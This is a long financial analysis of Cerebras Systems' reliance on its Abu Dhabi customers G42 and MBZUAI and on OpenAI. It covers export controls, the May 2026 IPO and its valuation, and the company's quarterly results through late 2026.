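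The easing of export controls has made Cerebras less likely than in 2024 to lose G42's orders because of US restrictions, but more likely to lose them to a competitor. Before November 2025, its licences may have given it an advantage with G42 over any chipmaker still waiting for one. Since July 2026, Nvidia and AMD have also been able to ship to G42 without a licence.

The July rule also allows OpenAI, which is on the approved list, to receive advanced AI systems in the UAE without a licence. If OpenAI wanted Cerebras machines there, Cerebras could have UAE business that did not depend on G42 or MBZUAI.

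### Remote use of machines in the United States

US export controls have mainly covered goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. A researcher in Abu Dhabi can log in to a supercomputer in California and receive the results without the chips leaving the United States. Cerebras can therefore still sell a system to a UAE customer that cannot import it, if the customer keeps it in the United States.

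The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could remove that option. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of restricted hardware much as it controls shipments. Cerebras warned in May 2026 that the bill "may impact third party access to our compute infrastructure".

The effect would depend on the rules the department wrote under the new power. If it copied the approved list for shipments, G42 could keep using its American machines, at least until April 2027, while MBZUAI might need a licence to log in. If it restricted only users with links to China, the UAE customers might notice little change, although G42 would have to check who was renting its capacity. Unlike a refused export licence, the strictest version would affect machines that customers had already paid for.

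The bill also matters for Cerebras's own cloud service. In May 2026 its leased data centres were all in the United States and Canada, so foreign cloud customers used its machines remotely.

Cerebras was also watching a milder rule, proposed by BIS in January 2024, that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Some providers would also have to report any foreigner who used their service to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The rule would add paperwork and might deter some customers, but it would not in itself stop a UAE customer from using Cerebras's machines.

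### The war with Iran

In February 2026, three months before Cerebras listed, the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Iran lies across the Gulf from the UAE, so the war put the region where Cerebras's largest customers are based at physical risk.

Cerebras treats the region's conflicts partly as a cost risk, listing them among the causes of unstable energy markets and a global power shortage. It says power is a significant part of the cost of running data centres. Higher energy prices would affect more than its UAE business, because they would also raise the cost of serving cloud customers from North America, including OpenAI.

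Cerebras also warns that worse relations between the United States and the Middle East could bring sanctions or new export controls, and that attention to the region's AI ambitions could lead the US government to refuse approvals.

The war has made the UAE a more dangerous place for a data centre, but so far it has also made it easier to export AI chips there. In the Federal Register notice of the July rule, the US government credits the UAE with "a key role" in the American operation, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the wider access to chips as a reward for that help. This help is probably only part of the explanation, since the two governments had agreed to cooperate on AI nine months before the fighting began.

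There is less evidence of how the war affected Cerebras's business in the UAE. Hardware revenue for January to March 2026 was $110.6 million, up 59 percent from a year earlier, according to Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Customer deposits rose by $14.0 million, compared with a fall of $159.6 million in the same quarter of 2025. A general halt to deliveries or advance payments would probably have lowered both figures. But the war covered only the later part of the 2026 quarter, and the totals include customers outside the UAE.

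Hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, from $96.8 million a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this to a deliberate move from selling machines to renting out capacity. Late deliveries to Abu Dhabi would also have lowered hardware revenue, so the figure alone does not rule out an effect of the war.

### What each threat would stop

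Refusing or revoking an export licence would do the most damage to new shipments. Cerebras would lose the sale and might have to return part of the customer's deposit. Hardware brought in more than half of the company's revenue in early 2026, but that share fell to about a third by the third quarter.

Cerebras could probably still use the machines. It uses its own systems in its cloud service, and in early 2025 it moved $40.5 million of inventory into property and equipment. If it had the space and power, it could use a system built for Abu Dhabi in an American data centre. It would then receive revenue gradually as rent instead of all at once from a sale.

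War is more likely to delay a shipment than to cancel it. If a system is awaiting acceptance, Cerebras cannot record revenue from it while the building is damaged or Cerebras's engineers cannot travel. Cerebras was not leasing any data centres in the UAE in May 2026, so its customers or their landlords would bear most of the direct cost of damage there.

Export controls also cover certain software and technical knowledge for advanced computers. Cerebras may therefore need permission to send an update, a repair manual or a replacement processor for a machine it legally delivered years earlier. It warns that tighter rules could leave it "unable to provide contractual warranty or other extended service obligations". That would threaten part of its services revenue and make customers wary of buying more machines. Systems in the United States avoid this problem, though a law on remote access could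 still prevent their foreign owners from using them.

Few UAE customers would keep paying for machines that export controls stopped them from receiving or using, though the controls do not block payment itself. War could affect payment more directly if Abu Dhabi moved money from AI to defence or repairs.

Cerebras's customers owed it little relative to its cash. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed about $39 million, which was 78 percent of Cerebras's receivables and roughly an eighth of MBZUAI's purchases that year. All customers together owed $62.6 million at the end of March 2026, when Cerebras had $1.7 billion in cash, so it could have absorbed a complete default. Cerebras is more exposed on advance payments it has not yet received, because a customer under strain can withhold them without defaulting.

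## The May 2026 offering and how investors and analysts weighed the two risks

Cerebras filed publicly for its second attempt at a listing on 17 April 2026, six months after it withdrew the first. The filing showed investors both dependences: the UAE customers had supplied 86 percent of 2025 revenue, and OpenAI accounted for most of a $24.6 billion backlog. Under an agreement dating from December 2025, OpenAI had ordered 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. It had also lent the company $1 billion and received warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares at a fixed price once certain conditions are met. The filing gave no price, but Renaissance Capital, which researches new listings, estimated that Cerebras might raise up to $2.0 billion, less than a third of what it had raised four weeks later.

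### From $115 to $185 in nine days

A company going public usually announces a price range, presents to large investors in a series of meetings called a roadshow, and sets the final price the evening before trading starts. Cerebras began its roadshow on 4 May and changed its terms twice.

| Date in May 2026 | Shares | Price per share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, first range | 28 million | $115–125 | up to $3.5 billion |
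| 11 May, raised range | 30 million | $150–160 | up to $4.8 billion |
| 13 May, final price | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion |
| 15 May, closing | 34.5 million | $185 | $6.38 billion |

The last row includes 4.5 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks selling the offering, had an option to buy. They bought all of them, according to Cerebras (2026).

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that investors had ordered more than 20 times the shares available by the time Cerebras raised its price range. That figure overstates real demand, because investors who expect the banks to cut their orders ask for more shares than they want. Twenty times the 28 million shares on offer is 560 million, more than two and a half times as many as the whole company would have after the offering.

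To gauge demand more accurately, Morgan Stanley, the lead bank, asked institutions how many shares they wanted and the highest price they would pay, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026). The answers were not made public, but they evidently did not discourage Cerebras. A week later it was telling investors to expect a price above even the raised range, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026).

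Trading opened on 14 May at $350, nearly double the offer price, and reached $385 during the day. The shares closed at $311.07, up 68 percent, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year's Biggest IPO* (2026). The offering was the largest listing by a US semiconductor company, ahead of the $5.23 billion that Arm raised in 2023, according to Capital Brief's *Cerebras nearly doubles in Nasdaq debut, capping largest US semiconductor listing*. At the closing price, the 34.5 million shares sold in the offering were worth about $4.3 billion more than buyers had paid Cerebras for them.

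### What buyers were paying for

Cerebras had about 215.1 million shares outstanding after the offering. At $185 each, they were worth $39.8 billion, or 78 times its 2025 revenue. Many press reports instead give the fully diluted value of $56.4 billion, which includes shares that employees and others may receive later through options, awards and warrants. OpenAI's warrants alone cover up to 33.4 million shares.

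| Shares counted | Value at $185 | Value at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, about 215 million | $39.8 billion (78 times revenue) | $67 billion (131 times) |
| Fully diluted, about 305 million | $56.4 billion (111 times) | $95 billion (186 times) |

Mixing undiluted and diluted share counts makes the rise in Cerebras's value look steeper than it was. The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* (2026) reports that the company's value rose from $26.6 billion to $56.4 billion in five weeks. The lower figure matches about 213 million shares at $125, so it leaves out the dilution that the higher one includes. The price per share rose by 48 percent between the top of the first range and the final price. It had already risen from the $89 that private investors paid in the funding round that closed in February, according to Axios' *Cerebras success could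 lead to IPO wave* (2026).

Past sales to the UAE customers can explain only a small part of these values. In April, Brendan Burke, research director at Futurum Group, put Nvidia's shares at roughly 20 to 25 times its revenue over the previous year. At 25 times revenue, the $439 million that the UAE customers spent in 2025 would be worth $11.0 billion, or 28 percent of Cerebras's value at the offer price. That multiple is generous, because Nvidia is very profitable and Cerebras lost money in 2025 apart from its one-off gain. Sales to all other customers that year would add $1.8 billion at the same multiple. The remaining $27 billion or so had to come from revenue that Cerebras had not yet earned.

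Even the backlog would not fill that gap. At the 2025 gross margin of 39 percent, $24.6 billion of contracted revenue would yield $9.6 billion in gross profit over the full life of the contracts, before any spending on research or administration. Buyers at $185 were therefore also counting on new orders, much better margins, or both.

Burke made a similar calculation after the first day of trading, in Futurum Group's *Cerebras' $95B First Day Valuation Sizes Up the 2028 XPU Opportunity*. Cerebras expected to earn about 15 percent of its backlog in 2026 and 2027 and another 43 percent, or $10.6 billion, in 2028 and 2029. Burke estimated 2028 revenue at $5.5 billion and applied a multiple of 17, in line with Nvidia's, which gave roughly the $95 billion the company was worth at the close. (The article misprints the closing share price as $331.07.) If the $10.6 billion is split evenly over the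 two years, the backlog accounts for $5.3 billion of the 2028 estimate. Most of the backlog is OpenAI's, so the estimate includes very little from new machine sales to Abu Dhabi.

### Whether OpenAI and AWS would reduce the risk

Nobody disputed that the UAE customers' share of revenue would fall if Cerebras delivered what it had contracted. If it delivered 15 percent of the backlog, or $3.7 billion, over 2026 and 2027, and the UAE customers and everyone else kept spending at their 2025 rates, the UAE customers would supply about a fifth of revenue over those two years without buying any less. Their share could fall further if they stopped buying, but Cerebras would then lose that revenue.

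Several commentators thought the OpenAI agreement was a good answer to the UAE risk. The Next Web wrote that it let investors treat the dependence on G42 as balanced by a second very large customer. Burke called the UAE share the "most glaring" risk in the April filing and the OpenAI agreement the strongest argument for the $23 billion valuation then under discussion. Burke reasoned that if OpenAI's fast coding tool, Codex Spark, spread as quickly as ChatGPT had, then within 18 to 24 months OpenAI could use up the 750 megawatts it had ordered and want more.

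Burke's case against the UAE revenue includes one misleading figure, a 34 percent fall in sales to customers with US billing addresses in 2025, from $282.7 million to $187.6 million. Most of the 2024 total was G42's spending, which fell sharply in 2025, so the decline doesn't show a loss of American demand. Revenue from customers other than the two in Abu Dhabi grew by at least 64 percent, from no more than about $43.5 million to about $71 million. This growth was healthy, but it started from a small base and was far too little to justify the share price.

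Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had signed a binding term sheet to install Cerebras systems in its own data centres and offer them through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Burke cited a Futurum survey in which 63.9 percent of companies deployed AI through managed cloud services of this kind. If the plan worked, demand would come from many businesses instead of one laboratory, although Cerebras would reach them all through AWS. The arrangement was still a plan in May 2026, and EnterpriseAM's *2026's largest US tech IPO has Abu Dhabi's AI thesis riding on* (2026) noted that the more global mix of revenue implied by the OpenAI and AWS deals was "not yet visible in the financials".

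Other commentators doubted that OpenAI reduced the risk at all. Four days after the filing, the analysis firm TechInsights wrote in *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) that customer concentration and geopolitics "remain unaddressed". The Next Web explained the appeal of the OpenAI agreement but called it "another concentration of a different kind", and said the business depended on three buyers. Two would be more accurate, given how many directors G42 and MBZUAI share. An unsigned, undated investor note summarised in AllMind's *Cerebras IPO* describes the most concrete risk of the new dependence, which is that OpenAI could move inference onto its own hardware.

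These views are compatible, because the same contract reduces the UAE share and increases reliance on OpenAI. The main question is which dependence is safer. OpenAI's commitment is legally stronger, since it must pay for contracted capacity while the UAE customers generally buy by separate order. Cerebras also needs no export licence to serve OpenAI from North America. But Cerebras had received years of revenue from Abu Dhabi and none yet under the new contract. Burke also worried about delivery, because Cerebras had never run data centres on anything like the required scale, and OpenAI could demand repayment of its $1 billion loan if capacity came late.

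### The case for the UAE tie as an asset

Commentators in the Gulf saw the same 86 percent more favourably. EnterpriseAM described the listing as the moment when American markets put a value on Abu Dhabi's AI strategy. It also reported that Cerebras was installing equipment in Stargate UAE, a large data centre project that also involves OpenAI and Nvidia. EnterpriseAM relayed the argument of Pavneet Kaur, of the business publication ITP, that a good offering price and a rise in the shares once trading began would vindicate the emirate's early bet on AI infrastructure.

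The offering met both of Kaur's conditions, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Most of the price was based on orders from an American laboratory, so the price is weak evidence about how much selling to Abu Dhabi was worth. It also doesn't show that Abu Dhabi made money on Cerebras shares, because it is unclear how many G42 still held.

Feldman made a better argument on the No Priors podcast about a week after the listing. According to Podcast Digest's *The Story Behind Cerebras' $63 Billion IPO* (2026), he described G42's order as a bridge that allowed Cerebras to rebuild its supply chain and test its machines in clusters far larger than any it could have afforded in its own laboratory. Cerebras already had that experience when OpenAI and AWS came looking for capacity. This argument is plausible, and the growth in production after 2023 supports it. However, it explains how past UAE sales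 helped Cerebras without giving shareholders any particular reason to expect more of them.

### Who gained from a high price

Many of the people praising Cerebras in May 2026 stood to gain from its success. The underwriters earned $4.3475 per share, or 2.35 percent of the price, for a total of $130.4 million on the main offering and $150 million including the extra shares. By custom, analysts at underwriting banks publish no research on a new listing for its first 25 days, so in May the banks exerted their influence by selling the shares rather than by rating them.

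Most of the investors whom journalists quoted owned Cerebras shares. In Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*, David Yakobovitch of DataPower Capital called Cerebras the only sizable independent American alternative to Nvidia left. DataPower had bought its shares only months before. Alvaro Filpo of Fabrica Ventures, an investor since 2022, estimated that his firm's original stake had grown more than sevenfold. Bloomberg's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026) reported that Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested $268 million since 2016, owned 8.1 percent of the shares, worth about $3.2 billion at the offer price.

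Filpo and Eric Vishria, a general partner at Benchmark, both stressed that their firms had not sold shares in the offering, and The Next Web remarked that Feldman had sold none. This is weak evidence of their confidence in the company, because Cerebras itself issued every share on sale. Feldman's stake was worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Customers and suppliers may also have had a financial interest in the offering. At Cerebras's request, the underwriters reserved up to 1.5 million shares at $185 for people chosen by management, who could include the company's business contacts. The full allotment would have gained $189 million in value by the end of the first day. The cover of the Cerebras prospectus does not name the recipients. OpenAI's interest is better documented. Futurum Group lists a Cerebras market value above $40 billion among the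 milestones for OpenAI's warrants. Cerebras was worth slightly less than that at the offer price and well over it at the first trade.

Burke owned no shares in any of the companies discussed in the articles, but Futurum does paid work for some of them and for many other technology companies. Most commentators had some commercial interest, and the more sceptical remarks tended to come from people without shares. Nick Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, thought Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good" and before larger AI companies could overshadow it.

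### How management answered

Roadshow meetings are closed to the public, so the closest evidence of what management told fund managers comes from the prospectus and the interviews Feldman gave around the time of the listing.

The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus emphasizes the customers Cerebras was going to have. A passage headed "Selected by the Leaders" discusses OpenAI and AWS and values the OpenAI agreement at more than $20 billion. The letter never mentions G42, MBZUAI or the UAE, although the UAE customers had paid for most of the growth it celebrates. Its closest references are to customers concerned about "data security and sovereignty" and to "lumpier hardware revenue". Cerebras disclosed the UAE customers' shares of revenue elsewhere in the prospectus.

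In an interview with Fortune on the first day of trading, Feldman said that public investors understand companies such as Cerebras and Nvidia that have a few very large customers, because those customers are the furthest ahead in AI (Nolan and Goldman, 2026, *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is 'not speculative' as shares double*). He is right that a few giant buyers dominate this market. But Nvidia's largest customers are separate companies that compete with one another, while the two that supplied 86 percent of Cerebras's revenue are related parties.

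In the same interview, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more demand for their products than computing power to meet it. He did not offer this as an answer on concentration, but it is a stronger argument, because a supplier that loses a customer during such a shortage can expect to find another. The argument applies well to capacity in Cerebras's own data centres, which it could rent to someone else within months. It applies less well to machines built to order for Abu Dhabi. The OpenAI agreement also stops Cerebras from selling certain products to named competitors of OpenAI, who may be among the buyers with the greatest need.

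### Reading risk from the price

Axios listed customer concentration among the drawbacks of the offering and concluded that "none of that really mattered" beside the growth of AI. That is a fair description of the first day of trading, but it is much harder to tell whether investors had considered the risk and dismissed it. The $185 price might already have included a discount for the dependence on the UAE. Investors might also have accepted the risk in order to own a fast-growing company, or given it little thought while competing for scarce shares.

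There is good evidence that scarcity played a part in the high price. Only about one share in seven was on sale in the main offering, and The Next Web attributes a fair part of the high price to the small supply. Feldman also promoted the shares as an unusual stake in a chipmaker with all its revenue from AI and none from gaming, graphics or personal computers. The timing also supports this explanation, because new information about either dependence can hardly account for the price rising from a range starting at $115 to $185 between 4 and 13 May. Investors had known about the 86 percent and the OpenAI agreement since 17 April at the latest, and Cerebras announced no comparable new customer while the price was rising.

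The shares fell when trading opened on 15 May, the second day, and Futurum Group took this as a sign that investors doubted how widely customers would adopt wafer-scale chips. But Axios reported that around 30 million more shares, held by employees, directors and officers, could be sold from that morning. This roughly doubled the supply, which could have lowered the price even if investors' views of the technology and the customers had not changed.

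The price swings were also large compared with the value of the UAE business. At Nvidia's multiple, that business was worth about $11 billion, while Cerebras's value rose by $27 billion between the offer and the first close. An investor who valued the UAE business at zero could still have found the offer price cheap compared with that close. Losing the UAE customers would have hurt Cerebras more than the $11 billion figure suggests, because their payments were supporting the company until OpenAI's began. Even so, the share price moved too much in a day to show what shareholders thought of one risk.

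### The comparison with CoreWeave

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips, listed on Nasdaq in March 2025 with revenue almost as concentrated in a few customers as Cerebras's. Its prospectus showed that Microsoft supplied 62 percent of 2024 revenue, the same share that MBZUAI later had at Cerebras. CoreWeave also had a new contract with OpenAI, worth up to $11.9 billion, that could reduce its dependence on Microsoft.

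| | CoreWeave, March 2025 | Cerebras, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest customers' share of revenue | 77% | 86% |
| Revenue in the previous year | $1.92 billion | $510.0 million |
| First price range | $47–55 | $115–125 |
| Offer price | $40 | $185 |
| Raised before extra shares | $1.5 billion | $5.55 billion |
| Change on first day | none | up 68% |
| Fully diluted value at offer price | about $23 billion | $56.4 billion |
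| Value as a multiple of revenue | about 12 | about 111 |

The comparison with CoreWeave suggests that customer concentration was not investors' main concern. CoreWeave depended heavily on Microsoft, one of the most creditworthy companies in the world, and needed no export licence to serve it from American data centres. Yet CoreWeave had to cut both its price and the number of shares, while Cerebras raised both. The contracts don't explain the difference either. CoreWeave had a backlog of $15.1 billion at the end of 2024, or about $27 billion with the OpenAI contract, so its buyers paid less than a dollar for each dollar of contracted revenue, while buyers of Cerebras paid $2.30.

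CoreWeave also had about $8 billion of debt, which makes its shares worth less for the same business, and it listed when technology stocks were weak. Cerebras sells a processor of its own design, and investors usually value that more highly than renting out Nvidia chips. These differences, and the much stronger market of May 2026, probably account for most of the gap in valuation.

CoreWeave's next few months are more informative than its first day of trading. By June 2025 its stock had risen more than fourfold from the offer price, while Microsoft's share of its revenue had grown to around 70 percent.

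## What the results from June to December 2026 showed about both dependences

Cerebras published three sets of quarterly results between its listing and December 2026. The first, on 23 June, covered January to March, before the offering. In that quarter the UAE customers accounted for 74 percent of revenue, down from 86 percent in 2025, and OpenAI accounted for about 9 percent.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
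|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | 23 June | 12 August | 12 November |
| Reported revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | – |
| Core revenue (company's adjusted measure) | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
| MBZUAI's share of reported revenue | 63% | – | – |
| G42's share | 11% | – | – |
| OpenAI's share | 9% | – | – |
| Receivables | $62.6 million | $123.4 million | – |
| Owed by MBZUAI | 41% | – | – |
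| Owed by G42 | 13% | – | – |
| Owed by an unnamed third customer | 32% | – | – |
| Backlog | $25.0 billion | $25.4 billion | about $26 billion |

The first column comes from Cerebras's quarterly filing, except for core revenue, which is from its June press release (Cerebras, 2026). The second column comes from Cerebras's August release (Cerebras, 2026), and the third from *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). A dash marks a figure that does not appear in the August release or Wheatley's article.

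The quarterly filing identifies Cerebras's large customers only as A, B and C, so the names in the table are inferred, though the inference is safe for the first two. Customers A and B are related parties of each other, and A owed 78 percent of receivables at the end of 2025, the same share as MBZUAI. Revenue billed to addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was $123.2 million in the first quarter, almost the same as revenue from customer A, which suggests that MBZUAI pays from Abu Dhabi while G42 still buys through a US address.

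Customer C owed about $20 million at the end of March but accounted for less than 10 percent of the quarter's revenue. OpenAI fits that description, but so would any other customer that Cerebras had billed in advance.

### Why the UAE share fell

A customer's share of revenue can fall because it buys less or because others buy more. Multiplying each share by total revenue distinguishes between these causes for the first quarter.

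| Customer | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | $24 million (24%) | $122 million (63%) |
| G42 | $64 million (64%) | $21 million (11%) |
| UAE customers together | $88 million (88%) | $143 million (74%) |
| OpenAI | – | $17 million (9%) |
| Everyone else | $12 million (12%) | $33 million (17%) |

The UAE customers spent 63 percent more than a year earlier, so their share fell only because spending by other customers grew faster. If all other customers' spending had stayed at $12 million, the UAE share would have risen to 92 percent. Customers other than OpenAI and the two UAE customers nearly tripled their spending to $33 million, which is the best sign so far of broader demand, but is less than half of what Cerebras spent on research and development in the quarter.

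Cerebras's revenue from OpenAI probably rose in the second quarter. The company's August release did not give each customer's share of revenue, but OpenAI's can be estimated from the balance of its $1 billion loan to Cerebras. Cerebras can repay the loan by subtracting OpenAI's bills from the balance instead of paying cash. These deductions came to about $22 million in the first quarter, when OpenAI brought in $16.9 million of revenue. In the second quarter the balance fell by another $65 million, and the cash flow statement shows no cash repayment. If revenue kept the same ratio to the deductions, OpenAI supplied roughly $50 million, or 28 percent of the total. The estimate is rough because Cerebras can bill OpenAI before recording the revenue.

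If everyone else spent at least as much as in the first quarter, the UAE customers spent no more than about $97 million. Their share would be at most 54 percent, and their spending would have dropped by about a third in three months. Hardware revenue fell by half, from $110.6 million to $54.1 million, which is consistent with such a drop. Customer deposits also fell, by $125.8 million, so customers were using up their advance payments faster than they made new ones. Cerebras doesn't break down the deposits by customer, but the UAE customers have been its main source of large advance payments.

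The UAE share fell in the first quarter because sales to other customers grew, and very probably fell further in the second partly because customers in Abu Dhabi bought less. The weak second quarter could still reflect the timing of deliveries, and hardware revenue recovered to $68.9 million in the third. For the UAE share to return to 74 percent, G42 and MBZUAI would have had to buy every machine Cerebras sold and about 60 percent of its services.

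### G42's promised shares

Share counts in the 2026 accounts also indicate that G42 never bought the 22.9 million shares it had contracted to buy. Cerebras labels its $363.3 million gain in the first half of 2025 "extinguishment of forward contract liability", so the obligation ended in that period. Cerebras had no Class N shares outstanding at the end of 2025 and only 3.7 million in June 2026. Its preferred shares increased by 30.4 million during 2025, but they brought in about $1.08 billion. That amount matches the private funding round that September, and the price per share was far above the $14.66 in G42's contract.

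G42 therefore almost certainly never took the large block, though these figures leave open whether it kept the shares it bought in 2021.

### What core revenue adds and removes

Since the listing, Cerebras has given its forecasts in "core revenue", a measure of its own that departs from US accounting rules in two ways.

Core revenue leaves out pass-through revenue, which is the money OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for certain data centre costs, such as rent, power and security. Cerebras must count these reimbursements as revenue under accounting rules, but it makes almost no profit on them. In the second quarter it took in $14.5 million and paid out $14.1 million.

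It also adds back contra-revenue, the deduction for warrants that Cerebras gives customers. A warrant lets a customer buy shares at a fixed price, often far below market value, so accountants treat it as a discount and subtract its value from revenue as the customer buys products or services.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million |
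| Less pass-through revenue | –$4.1 million | –$14.5 million |
| Plus warrant deductions | +$2.1 million | +$44.3 million |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million |

Reported revenue fell by 7 percent between the two quarters, but core revenue rose by 10 percent.

Removing pass-through revenue is reasonable, since that revenue rises with electricity bills even when Cerebras's business hasn't grown. Adding back the warrants is harder to defend. They take no cash from the company, but existing shareholders give up part of their ownership to win the sale, much as they would give up part of the price in a discount. At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet, up from $152 million six months earlier, and it will deduct that value from revenue over the coming years.

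Cerebras calculates customer shares from reported revenue, so applying them to core revenue gives the wrong dollar amounts. The error is small in the first quarter. The UAE customers' $143 million is 74 percent of reported revenue and 75 percent of core revenue, assuming that none of the adjustments relate to them. In the second quarter, core revenue was $30 million higher than reported revenue. A customer without warrants that spent $90 million that quarter would account for 50 percent of reported revenue but 43 percent of core revenue. Core revenue therefore makes Cerebras look less dependent on such a customer, and more dependent on one whose purchases come with a large warrant discount.

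OpenAI holds warrants, but its share of revenue changes less than one might expect because the two adjustments have opposite effects. In the second quarter, services revenue was $126.0 million as reported and $127.7 million on the core measure. Most of the gap in total revenue came from hardware, where warrants reduced $82.1 million of sales to $54.1 million. Cerebras did not identify the hardware buyer or buyers. If they were outside the UAE, the UAE share was lower than the 54 percent estimated above, and Cerebras had gained a substantial new market for its machines by giving a discount of about a third on its hardware sales that quarter.

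### Why the backlog turns into revenue slowly

Cerebras reported a backlog of $25.4 billion on 12 August and forecast core revenue of $880–890 million for 2026. At that annual rate, it would need almost 29 years to fulfil its contracts. It plans to fulfil them faster, and the main obstacle is finding buildings.

Cerebras can record revenue from OpenAI's contract only after it secures a data centre with enough power, installs and connects the systems, and makes the capacity available. It then records the revenue over three or four years, a term OpenAI can extend to five. If a building is six months late, the revenue starts six months late, even if the machines are ready. In June, Feldman said, "Buildings are the limiting factor" (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*).

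Meanwhile, Cerebras has to spend money before the revenue comes in. Its lease liabilities more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $262 million to $569 million. At the end of March, $294.7 million of its property and equipment, nearly half of the total before depreciation, was still under construction, so it was not yet generating revenue. The company spent $548.9 million on property and equipment in six months, well above its revenue for the same period.

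Cerebras has also had to rent back computing capacity that it had deployed at other customers. This lowered its adjusted gross margin in the second quarter by about 5 percentage points, to 40.6 percent, according to a news report on the August results by Rooprai and Cherney. In their account, finance chief Bob Komin did not name those customers. G42 and MBZUAI had bought most of the machines Cerebras had ever sold, and many of G42's were in the United States, so at least some of the rented capacity probably belonged to them. If so, Cerebras was relying on its old customers to serve its new one, and the two dependences were less separate than they appear in the revenue table.

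By August Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, but OpenAI alone had ordered 750 megawatts. OpenAI also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. Cerebras must also find space for other cloud customers, including the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable, which signed capacity agreements in the second quarter.

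The company's timetable for the $25.0 billion backlog it had at the end of March shows how late most of the money will come:

| Period | Share of backlog | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 16% | $4.0 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 45% | $11.3 billion |
| After March 2030 | 39% | $9.8 billion |

Cerebras says it plans to more than triple revenue in 2027. (Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* has only "more than double".) Exactly tripling the 2026 forecast would give about $2.7 billion, or roughly $3.3 billion when added to revenue from the last nine months of 2026. Cerebras would then need another $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2028, about the quarterly average for 2027, to reach the $4.0 billion in its backlog timetable. Tripling revenue would therefore meet the timetable only if nearly all of this revenue came from the backlog.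 Because Cerebras sells most of its hardware through separate orders outside the backlog, it will have to more than triple its revenue or fall behind schedule. The comparison is approximate because the backlog includes some pass-through revenue and the core forecast does not.

By March there was no sign of delay. Cerebras expected to recognise 16 percent of the backlog as revenue within two years, up from the 15 percent it had expected three months earlier. It warns that customers can ask for later delivery, which would change the timing.

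At the end of June Cerebras classed $736.0 million of the OpenAI loan as a current liability, meaning that it expected to settle that amount within a year. If it does so through services, OpenAI's bills up to mid-2027 will have to be many times the $65 million credited in the second quarter. Those bills will bring in little new cash, because OpenAI has in effect already paid them. Cerebras can afford this for now, because it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, most of it from the offering. But the loan can fall due at once if the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, so losing OpenAI in that way would cost Cerebras cash as well as future sales.

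A building shortage limits hardware sales much less, because the customers find the space themselves. According to Wheatley, Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for Nvidia's processors were creating an opening for Cerebras to sell hardware. The UAE customers are thus more useful to Cerebras during the shortage than one would expect from their shrinking share, because selling to them lets Cerebras turn finished machines into revenue within a quarter.

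### How the shares responded

The share price moved by more than 10 percent after each of the three announcements. The reported reasons for the two falls, margins and a revenue miss, had little to do with Abu Dhabi.

In June, Cerebras announced that first-quarter revenue had nearly doubled and forecast higher revenue for the year than analysts expected. The shares fell from a close of $227.34 to $201.44 in after-hours trading, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Dina attributes the fall to the company's warning that its core gross margin would drop from 46.5 percent to between 36 and 38 percent because of the shortage of data centre space. The second-quarter margin was better than forecast, at 40.6 percent.

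Cerebras's shares fell again, by almost 12 percent, the day after the August results. Barchart's *Cerebras Stock Sinks 12% on Q2 Revenue Miss* attributes the drop to revenue of $180 million, against an expected $194 million. That comparison may be unfair, because the $180 million is reported revenue, after $44.3 million of warrant deductions, while Cerebras beat its own forecast, which was for core revenue. If some analysts had estimated one measure and some the other, their average would fall between the two, as $194 million does. Investors still had good reason to be disappointed with the reported figure, because it showed how much of its growth Cerebras was buying with its own shares.

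The shares fell 16 percent over two sessions and, even after a partial recovery, were about 43 percent below their high soon after the listing, according to The Motley Fool's *Cerebras Stock Looks Like a Buy Due to an OpenAI Relationship*. If that high was the first day's $385, the price was about $219, still above the $185 offering price. Few investors can have bought at the peak, so measuring the decline from there makes it look more severe than it was for most of them.

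The recovery followed praise from the brokerage Wedbush Securities for Cerebras's role in powering the ultrafast mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Wedbush was right that running a leading laboratory's newest model is strong evidence that the technology works, but this does not show that Cerebras can do without OpenAI. The Motley Fool also gave the OpenAI relationship as a reason to buy, though a sceptic would call it customer concentration. According to Zhitong Finance, management expected OpenAI to remain an important part of revenue in 2027.

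Rooprai and Cherney raised the opposite worry, that slowing adoption by customers would deepen doubts about whether Cerebras could take business from Nvidia. Nvidia had strengthened its inference products with technology licensed from Groq, a rival designer of fast inference chips. This competition affects customer concentration because Cerebras can reduce OpenAI's share only by winning other buyers from Nvidia.

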